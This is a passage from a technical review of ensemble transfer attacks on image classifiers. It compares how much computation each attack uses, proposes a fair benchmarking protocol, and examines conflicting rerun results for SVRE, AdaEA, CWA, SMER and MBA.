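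These comparisons across papers are rough, because the two groups may have used different images and different trained copies of the networks. But a 28-point difference between two baselines with the same name is far larger than most gains in this literature. The most obvious explanation is that at $R = 1$ and without momentum, steps that reverse direction leave much of the allowed change unused. An attack that steadies the direction then has a large advantage, which shrinks when plain averaging has enough steps to use the full allowed change.

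Adding steps made plain averaging with momentum worse in SVRE's control, but appears to have made it much better without momentum and with a larger step size. Whether ten steps is a fair setting therefore depends on the base attack.

Step settings can differ even within a single table. On CIFAR-10, *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* compares several ensemble attacks using the plain iterative attack. Its SVRE results match those in AdaEA's paper to two decimal places on all eight targets, so they appear to come from that paper's runs with 20 steps of 2 units, although the comparison's stated setting is 10 steps of 0.8.

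### Other uses of the same computation

An attacker can keep the number of steps at ten and compute more gradients within each step, averaging them over random points near the current image, transformed copies of it, or more surrogates. Averaging makes the gradient less dependent on one exact image or on a few models, so it is more likely than extra steps to improve transfer.

Xiong and colleagues published results that allow a useful comparison of this kind, although they don't present it as one. Plain averaging with SI-TI-DIM takes 200 gradient computations, because SI-TI-DIM uses five scaled copies of the image, while SVRE with TI-DIM takes 360. The table gives success rates in per cent.

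| Attack | Gradients | Four held-out networks | Three adversarially trained networks | Nine other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVRE with TI-DIM | 360 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 86.1 |
| Plain averaging with SI-TI-DIM | 200 | 97.1 | 94.4 | 89.8 |

(In the held-out tests, with three surrogates, the counts are 270 and 150.)

Plain averaging does better than SVRE in every column with a little over half the computation. Its leads are small in the first two columns, but SVRE should have been ahead if it were the better use of 360 gradient computations. Adding SVRE to the scaled copies raises success by a further 1.3 to 3.8 points but takes 1,800 gradient computations. Nobody has tested plain averaging with 45 copies, which would take the same number.

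In a similar comparison, extra surrogates helped more than extra copies. Xiong and colleagues also tested Admix, an attack that mixes small portions of other photographs into the image and computes 15 gradients for each surrogate per step. On Inception v3 alone, Admix with TI-DIM used 150 gradient computations and fooled the adversarially trained targets 74.3% of the time. Plain averaging over four surrogates, with TI-DIM but no copies, used 40 and fooled them 83.1% of the time.

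Yang and colleagues ran many of these attacks in two settings, A and B, each with a different set of four surrogates. Each setting has eight targets, and six targets appear in both. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Gradients | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, MI-FGSM | 40 | 45.2 | 72.6 |
| CWA | 80 | 46.5 | 73.2 |
| AdaEA | 80, plus forward passes | 45.8 | 73.8 |
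| SMER | 160, plus forward passes | 56.0 | 80.4 |
| SVRE | 360 | 56.4 | 79.8 |
| Plain averaging, random resizing | 40 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| Plain averaging, 5 scaled copies | 200 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Plain averaging, 20 nearby points | 840 | 64.8 | 85.9 |
| Plain averaging, 20 frequency-altered copies | 800 | 81.5 | 92.6 |
| Plain averaging, all 20 surrogates | 200 | – | 93.2 |

Plain averaging with random resizing beats all four specialised ensemble attacks in both settings without extra gradient computations. Scaled copies are less reliable, beating SVRE by 13 points in setting A but trailing it by about five in setting B. Using 20 surrogates in setting B beats SVRE by 13 points with fewer gradient computations, though it also uses information from 16 more models.

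This table shows that a ten-point gain over plain MI-FGSM is unimpressive for 360 gradient computations. It doesn't show that an attacker should choose between random resizing and SVRE or SMER, since random resizing can be combined with either. The gain from an ensemble method also depends on the base attack. With translation smoothing, SVRE improved on plain averaging by 12.0 points in setting A and 3.5 in setting B, while AdaEA changed the result by less than a point in either setting.

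The success rates below come from the experiments on CWA with four ordinary ResNets as surrogates. They are percentages averaged over the individual targets, and the convolutional targets again exclude AlexNet. VMI averages gradients over nearby points, and SSA averages them over frequency-altered copies of the image. RAP repeatedly searches for the small change that would weaken the attack most, then strengthens the attack against it.

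| Attack | Gradients | 12 convolutional targets | 3 transformers | 8 adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40 | 85.9 | 58.3 | 34.8 |
| Random resizing | 40 | 92.6 | 69.9 | 37.4 |
| CWA | 80 | 95.0 | 53.1 | 36.7 |
| VMI | 800 | 95.5 | 83.5 | 44.5 |
| SSA | 800 | 97.5 | 84.1 | 49.2 |
| RAP | 13,600 | 90.2 | 56.9 | 36.8 |

CWA needs the least computation to reach 95% on the convolutional targets. It comes within half a point of VMI there with a tenth as much computation. On transformers, it scores almost 17 points lower than random resizing. RAP computes 340 times as many gradients as random resizing and does worse on all three groups, so extra computation doesn't improve transfer by itself.

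None of this explains CWA's results when the surrogates include adversarially trained models. On the two large XCiT targets, CWA succeeded more than 70% of the time, while no attack in that comparison without CWA's inner loop exceeded 45%. Those weaker attacks included VMI, SSA and RAP, which each compute at least ten times as many gradients per image as CWA. Evidently, more computation can't make up for using the one surrogate that resembles the target less effectively than CWA does.

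### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test would fix the total number of gradient computations and configure each method to make the best use of them. With a total of 360, SVRE runs in its standard configuration, and the table lists the controls it should be compared with.

| Control | How it uses 360 gradient computations | What a lead for SVRE would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Longer attack | 90 steps × 4 surrogates | Extra steps explain the gain |
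| Transformed copies | 10 steps × 4 surrogates × 9 copies | Averaging over versions of the image works as well |
| Nearby points | 10 steps × 4 surrogates × 9 points | Averaging over a neighbourhood works as well |
| Inner loop without the correction | 10 outer steps × 36 single-surrogate gradients | Visiting surrogates separately is enough |
| More surrogates | 10 steps × 36 surrogates | A larger pool works as well |

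The last control is useful for a practical question about computing cost, but it gives plain averaging more information by letting it use a larger pool of surrogates. SVRE should therefore have access to the same pool, for example by drawing a new set of four surrogates at each outer step.

The rest of the protocol would be as follows:

1. **Report several budgets.** Run each method with at most 40, 80, 160 and 360 gradient computations and plot its best result within each limit. A method that does worse with more steps may stop early. Count forward passes separately, and measure every method's running time on the same hardware.

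2. **Tune every method equally.** Give each one the same number of trial settings for its step size, number of steps and decay factor. Plain averaging should get to try a step of a fifth of the cap if CWA uses one, and the values of $R$ should appear next to the results.

3. **Tune and test on different targets.** Choose the settings on one group of models and images and report results on another. This matters most for methods with many adjustable parts, since these have more ways to fit the tuning targets.

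4. **Use the same base attacks.** If one method has momentum, random resizing or scaled copies, the others should have them too. Test at least one strong base attack, because a gain over MI-FGSM may largely disappear once the attack includes random resizing.

5. **Include simple fixes for unequal gradients.** Run plain averaging on losses, on logits and on gradients rescaled to equal length. Otherwise a method can appear to resolve conflicts between surrogates when it has only stopped one of them from dominating the average.

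6. **Report targets by type.** Give separate results for convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained models, and say which of them have relatives among the surrogates. Leave out images that a target misclassifies before the attack.

7. **Measure the perturbation.** Two attacks under the same cap can change the image by very different amounts. Reporting the average change per pixel value would show whether a method found a better direction or simply used more of the allowed range.

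8. **Compare methods image by image.** If two attacks with similar success rates disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them is about one percentage point. Attacks that make random choices need several runs as well, because this figure doesn't include the variation between seeds.

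## What independent reruns found

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 is the closest to a neutral test of these attacks. They ran plain averaging, SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER on the same surrogates and images, with the same cap on pixel changes. None of the four specialised attacks clearly beat plain averaging. Results from other papers that reran these attacks differ from the benchmark's and from one another, sometimes by tens of points, and some of these differences have traceable causes.

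### Four surrogates and nine hidden targets

The benchmark's surrogates are ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, four convolutional networks from different families. Each attack used MI-FGSM as its base and ran for ten steps on the usual 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues then tested the images on four transformers, five defences and the four surrogates themselves. Their headline figure averages all 13 results, so nearly a third of it measures success on the models used to craft the images.

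The table gives that average and then recalculates it without the surrogates. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | All 13 models | Nine hidden targets | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 43.2 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
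| MBA | 74.1 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 56.6 |

The recalculation mostly helps SMER. SMER fooled its own surrogates 95% to 97% of the time, compared with at least 99.4% for plain averaging. That gap accounts for three quarters of SMER's deficit in the published average, but it doesn't matter for a transfer attack, which targets other models.

In Wang and colleagues' table, only AdaEA beats equal-weight averaging, by 0.4 points on the hidden targets, and CWA is nine points behind averaging. This doesn't support their takeaway that "simple equal-weight averaging is suboptimal" and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform it. They also say that ensemble attacks consistently do well on convolutional networks, but every undefended convolutional network in this test was a surrogate.

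Plain averaging, SVRE, AdaEA and SMER all fall within 1.2 points of one another, so the benchmark can't rank them. Gaps this small are probably noise, because a difference on one target can easily have a standard error of about a point, and averaging over nine targets tested on the same images reduces that error only partly. Nearly all of AdaEA's lead comes from one defence, a denoising network called HGD, on which AdaEA gained 3.3 points and SVRE lost 4.4.

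These attacks also score almost the same on two of the nine targets. Plain averaging and the four specialised attacks all score between 43.0% and 43.9% on the adversarially trained network, and between 30.6% and 31.4% on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Leaving out both targets slightly widens the gaps between the attacks but doesn't change their order.

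### How far to trust the benchmark

Wang and colleagues gave each attack the same number of steps, but with their published settings, the specialised attacks compute two to nine times as many gradients as plain averaging. Their failure to outperform averaging despite this extra computation is stronger evidence against them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses, but they don't report it for their own results.

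The settings are a bigger worry, especially for CWA. The benchmark paper lists one step size, 1.6 units on the 0-to-255 scale, and leaves the details of each attack to the accompanying code. In the CWA paper, Chen and colleagues used steps of 3.2 units and found that success dropped sharply below about 2.6. If the benchmark gave CWA the common step size, it ran the attack in a range already known to work badly. Consistent with this, CWA fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate only 87.1% of the time, while every other attack in the table fooled it at least 91% of the time. But the short step may not be the whole explanation, since CWA also trailed plain averaging on transformers in Chen and colleagues' own test with four ordinary ResNets.

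The benchmark's ensemble also lacked the surrogates that had given AdaEA and CWA their largest gains, which were a mix of transformers and convolutional networks for AdaEA and adversarially trained models for CWA. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether AdaEA can rebalance a mixed ensemble or whether CWA makes better use of a robust surrogate. They do test the broader claim that these methods improve on equal weights in general, and in this setting the methods didn't.

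It is not entirely clear how the baseline averages the models' outputs. Wang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who averaged probabilities, but most of the papers that introduced the specialised attacks compare against averaged logits. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best way of averaging beat the worst by almost ten points, so if the benchmark did average probabilities, a baseline with averaged logits might have scored differently.

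### MBA and the value of better surrogates

MBA (More Bayesian Attack) beats plain averaging by 10.8 points on the hidden targets, far too much to be noise. It does better on eight of the nine, including by 21.5 points on ViT, but does 11.5 points worse on NRP, the network that tries to remove adversarial changes.

This lead comes from the models MBA averages over, not from weighting. Ordinary training produces one set of parameters for a network. A Bayesian approach instead looks for a probability distribution, called the posterior, over parameters that would all fit the training data reasonably well. MBA approximates the posterior by fine-tuning a surrogate once. It then draws several versions of the network from the result and raises their average loss, so the attack step is a form of plain averaging.

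MBA may even have started from a single network. According to the benchmark's caption, all the ensemble attacks used the four surrogates, but the results for individual models suggest otherwise. Ghost Networks, which makes altered copies of a network, fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and Inception v3 only 51.6%, which would be strange if it had attacked both directly. In the targeted test, MBA scored 97.1% on ResNet-50 and 39.4% on Inception v3. Most likely, both attacks and a related one, LGV, used ResNet-50 alone. LGV trains a network further with a high learning rate, saves several versions during that training and attacks them one at a time.

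The same benchmark includes many attacks on a single ResNet-50, which give context for the ensemble results. The next table uses the same nine hidden targets.

| Attack | Networks used | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 27.7 |
| LGV | Versions of a retrained network, probably ResNet-50 | 44.4 |
| Plain averaging | Four ordinary networks | 52.2 |
| GRA | ResNet-50 | 59.5 |
| MBA | Versions of a fine-tuned network, probably ResNet-50 | 63.0 |
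| DRA | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 82.2 |

DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how real photographs in each class are distributed. Using one network, it beat plain averaging over four networks by 30 points. GRA changes only how the attack computes its gradient at each step, without retraining, and it also beat the four-model ensemble. LGV's result shows that further training alone isn't enough to replace three extra surrogates.

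Wang and colleagues reasonably warn against direct comparisons between categories of attack, because an attacker can combine them. Someone could run DRA on four fine-tuned networks, or give SVRE better surrogates, and the gains might add up. Fine-tuning also needs training data and computation before the first attack, which a count of gradients per image leaves out. Still, changing the surrogate added tens of points in this benchmark, compared with less than one point from changing how to combine four ordinary surrogates.

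### The targeted results mostly measure the surrogates

The benchmark also has a targeted test with 300 steps, and there the published averages look terrible for the specialised attacks. Plain averaging scores 26.2%, SVRE 9.6% and AdaEA 8.0%, while MBA scores 40.5%. Splitting up the averages gives a very different picture (success rates in per cent):

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 | Nine other targets |
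|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7 | 40.4 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 0.3 |
| SVRE | 9.2 | 50.2 | 20.6 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| AdaEA | 19.9 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| MBA | 97.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 39.4 | 24.5 |

Plain averaging's 26.2% comes almost entirely from the four convolutional networks. It almost never transferred to the other nine targets, where SVRE did better. About half of SVRE's total on those nine comes from NRP, but without NRP, SVRE still averages 2.2%, against 0.3% for plain averaging. Tang and colleagues also found that SVRE did better in targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, where it raised the success rate with the gradient-smoothing attack TIM from 1.7% to 4.0%.

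The targeted table doesn't name its surrogates, unlike the untargeted one. If they were the same four networks, SVRE and AdaEA failed to fool most of their own surrogates even after 300 steps, which would mean the attacks hadn't converged. Plain averaging would also have struggled with VGG-16, perhaps because the other networks dominated its average. If the surrogates were different, the first four columns partly measure transfer. Either way, the test shows little about how well SVRE or AdaEA work in targeted attacks when properly set up.

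SVRE's inner loop may be part of the problem, because gradients collected far from the current image could keep the attack from making the small adjustments needed to reach one chosen label.

AdaEA has a more specific difficulty. It gives surrogate $i$ more weight when the ratio $s_{k,i}/s_{k,k}$ is high, meaning that a step along $i$'s gradient leaves surrogate $k$ with a high loss. A targeted attack tries to lower the loss for the chosen label, so a high ratio then identifies a gradient that transfers badly. The usual way to turn an untargeted attack into a targeted one is to flip the sign of the loss, but this doesn't fix the weights, because the two minus signs cancel:

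$$\frac{-s_{k,i}}{-s_{k,k}} = \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}} .$$

Suppose surrogate $k$'s own gradient lowers its loss to 2, while two other gradients lower it to 3 and 6. The ratios for those two are 1.5 and 3, so the less useful gradient gets more weight. With AdaEA's constant of 10, differences this large would put almost all the weight on one surrogate. AdaEA's results of 78.2% on Inception v3 and 0.5% on VGG-16 would fit such a failure. It is only a guess that the benchmark's code made this mistake, but it is worth checking for when running AdaEA on targeted attacks.

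### SVRE in the AdaEA paper

The most dramatic result against an older method comes from the AdaEA paper. There, Chen and colleagues ran SVRE on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional and two transformer surrogates, using four base attacks:

| Base attack | Plain averaging (%) | SVRE (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 12.8 | 21.3 | +8.5 |
| Plain iterative | 28.0 | 30.1 | +2.1 |
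| MI-FGSM | 37.1 | 23.0 | −14.0 |
| Random resizing | 72.4 | 33.5 | −39.0 |

Something seems to have gone wrong in the last two rows. Adding momentum raised the success rate of plain averaging by nine points but lowered that of SVRE by seven. With random resizing, plain averaging fooled ResNet-50 90.3% of the time, while SVRE fooled it only 39.3% of the time, less often than it did without resizing. Xiong and colleagues had instead found that SVRE improved both MI-FGSM and an attack that included random resizing.

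One known difference is that Chen and colleagues used four inner steps instead of the original 16. The first of these is a step of plain averaging, so only three random picks make a difference. On average they reach

$$4\left[1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^3\right] \approx 2.3$$

different surrogates, compared with almost all four in the original version. A shorter loop should therefore get less out of visiting the surrogates separately.

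But it shouldn't cause a loss of 39 points. Judging by SVRE's original tests with different numbers of inner steps, four steps should give a smaller gain. Random resizing could add noise and weaken SVRE's correction, since SVRE subtracts one gradient from another and the two may come from differently resized copies. But the original experiments had the same issue and SVRE still gained. An error in the code or a badly chosen step size seems more likely, and checking how often SVRE fooled its own surrogates would have helped to find it. These two rows are poor evidence against SVRE, and they probably exaggerate AdaEA's lead over it.

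### Figures that may not be reruns

Tang and colleagues' results for plain averaging and SVRE probably come from Xiong and colleagues' earlier paper rather than a new experiment. They cover three adversarially trained networks and four base attacks, and all eight averages match the earlier ones to within a tenth of a point. SVRE picks surrogates at random, and the original figures are averages over five runs, so a rerun would be unlikely to match them so closely. The gains on JPEG compression and on a leading defence from the 2017 contest also match.

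The rows for AdaEA and SMER must be new, because Xiong and colleagues tested neither attack. If the older rows are copies, the table compares results from different code. The results against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels in the image look suspicious. With MI-FGSM, plain averaging scored 39.7% against it, SVRE 43.4%, AdaEA 69.8% and SMER 83.2%. AdaEA did worse than plain averaging on the adversarially trained networks and on a defence that randomly resizes the image, so its 30-point lead here probably means that the newer attacks faced a weaker version of the colour-reduction defence.

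This also affects the comparison between SMER and SVRE. SMER's eight-point lead on the adversarially trained networks had suggested that SVRE's inner loop works at least as well without the variance correction. That may still be true, but the lead no longer comes from a clean comparison. The tests with mixed surrogates are better evidence, since Xiong and colleagues never ran that setting. In those tests, with MI-FGSM, SMER beat SVRE by 5.4 points on convolutional targets and 13.6 on transformers.

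### The same attacks in different papers

The table below shows the gains over plain averaging, in percentage points, that researchers measured for attacks they hadn't designed. Each figure is an average over that experiment's individual targets, excluding AlexNet for the CWA paper. Rows use ImageNet images unless marked CIFAR-10.

| Who ran it | Surrogates | Base attack | SVRE | AdaEA | CWA | SMER |
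|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4 convolutional families | MI-FGSM | −0.8 | +0.4 | −9.0 | −0.5 |
| AdaEA's designers, CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | Plain iterative | +2.1 | – | – | – |
| AdaEA's designers, CIFAR-10 | Same | MI-FGSM | −14.0 | – | – | – |
| AdaEA's designers | Same | Plain iterative | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| SMER's designers | Same | Plain iterative | −1.1 | +16.9 | – | – |
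| SMER's designers | Same | MI-FGSM | −0.4 | +2.4 | – | – |
| SMER's designers | Same | TIM | +5.7 | +10.8 | – | – |
| SMER's designers | Same | TI-DIM | +9.6 | +6.5 | – | – |
| HEAT's designers | Same | Plain iterative | – | +19.9 | – | – |
| CWA's designers | 4 ResNets | MI-FGSM | +5.6 | – | – | – |
| SEA's designers, setting A | 4 networks | MI-FGSM | +11.2 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +10.8 |
| SEA's designers, setting B | 4 convolutional networks | MI-FGSM | +7.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +7.8 |

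Every rerun in this table except the one by Wang and colleagues comes from a paper promoting a rival attack. Those researchers had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to look for mistakes in the others. A loss for an older attack in such a paper is therefore weak evidence against it, while a gain is fairly strong evidence for it.

**AdaEA** shows the clearest pattern. Three papers ran it on ImageNet with the same four surrogate architectures and no momentum. The AdaEA paper reported a gain of 3.0 points over plain averaging, while the SMER and HEAT papers reported 16.9 and 19.9. The step settings are a likely reason for the difference. The SMER and HEAT papers used ten short steps, which weaken plain averaging without momentum, while the AdaEA paper used 20 longer ones. When MI-FGSM adds momentum to steady the steps, AdaEA gains at most 2.4 points in any ImageNet rerun.

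AdaEA's gain over plain averaging can also return with a different base attack. In Tang and colleagues' tests with TIM, which smooths the gradient, AdaEA beat plain averaging by 13.7 points on transformers and 7.2 on convolutional networks. On transformers, plain averaging succeeded 78.5% of the time with MI-FGSM but 46.1% with TIM, so AdaEA recovered some of what smoothing had lost. An attacker targeting transformers would still have done better using plain averaging with MI-FGSM, which scored 18.7 points higher than AdaEA with TIM.

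The results for **SVRE** are harder to explain. In the CWA paper, it seems to have been run with only about a third of the recommended computation, yet it still beat plain averaging by 5.6 points. It also beat CWA on the three transformers in that test, by 66.5% to 53.1%. The SEA paper reports gains of 7 to 11 points for SVRE. Both papers propose rival methods, so SVRE probably does improve on MI-FGSM in some settings.

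The mix of surrogates may determine which settings those are. With four ResNets, plain averaging can overfit to features that the whole family shares, and SVRE's look-ahead may reduce this. The benchmark's four networks came from different families, so plain averaging may already have avoided much of that overfitting. On the SMER paper's mixed ensemble, SVRE with MI-FGSM gained 3.6 points on convolutional targets and lost 3.7 on transformers, which fits this explanation. With TI-DIM, however, SVRE gained 9 to 10 points on both, so similarity among the surrogates can't be the only factor.

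The SMER and SEA papers both report that **SMER** gains about 8 to 11 points with MI-FGSM, but SMER showed no gain in the benchmark. The two papers' agreement carries some weight because SEA is a competing method. SMER also did poorly on its own surrogates in the benchmark, which suggests that its settings there weren't ideal. The benchmark alone is therefore not enough to conclude that SMER doesn't work. However, the papers' agreement covers only comparisons with equal steps, not equal computation.

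**CWA** has the weakest support outside its own paper. The SEA paper reports gains of about one point, which could easily be noise, and the benchmark reports a large loss. Neither result covers CWA with an adversarially trained surrogate, the case in which it had done so well. The results against NRP also conflict. In the CWA paper, using CWA with four ResNets cut success from 77.0% to 38.6%, while in the benchmark CWA had the highest score of any ensemble attack, at 96.0%.

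Some of the remaining spread may come from differently trained versions of the same network. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a library of ready-made networks, has updated its ResNets with stronger training that makes them harder to fool. Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" can therefore be attacking networks with quite different weaknesses. Results can also change with the pool of targets. Brau and colleagues found that ensemble attacks that had done well in their original papers failed to generalise to harder pairings.

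A few extra runs with the benchmark's code would resolve much of this. Replacing its four surrogates with four ResNets would test whether SVRE gains more from similar networks. Running CWA with both step sizes would show how much of its nine-point loss comes from the settings. The first question about SMER is why it failed on 3% to 5% of images against the surrogates themselves, which plain averaging fooled almost every time.
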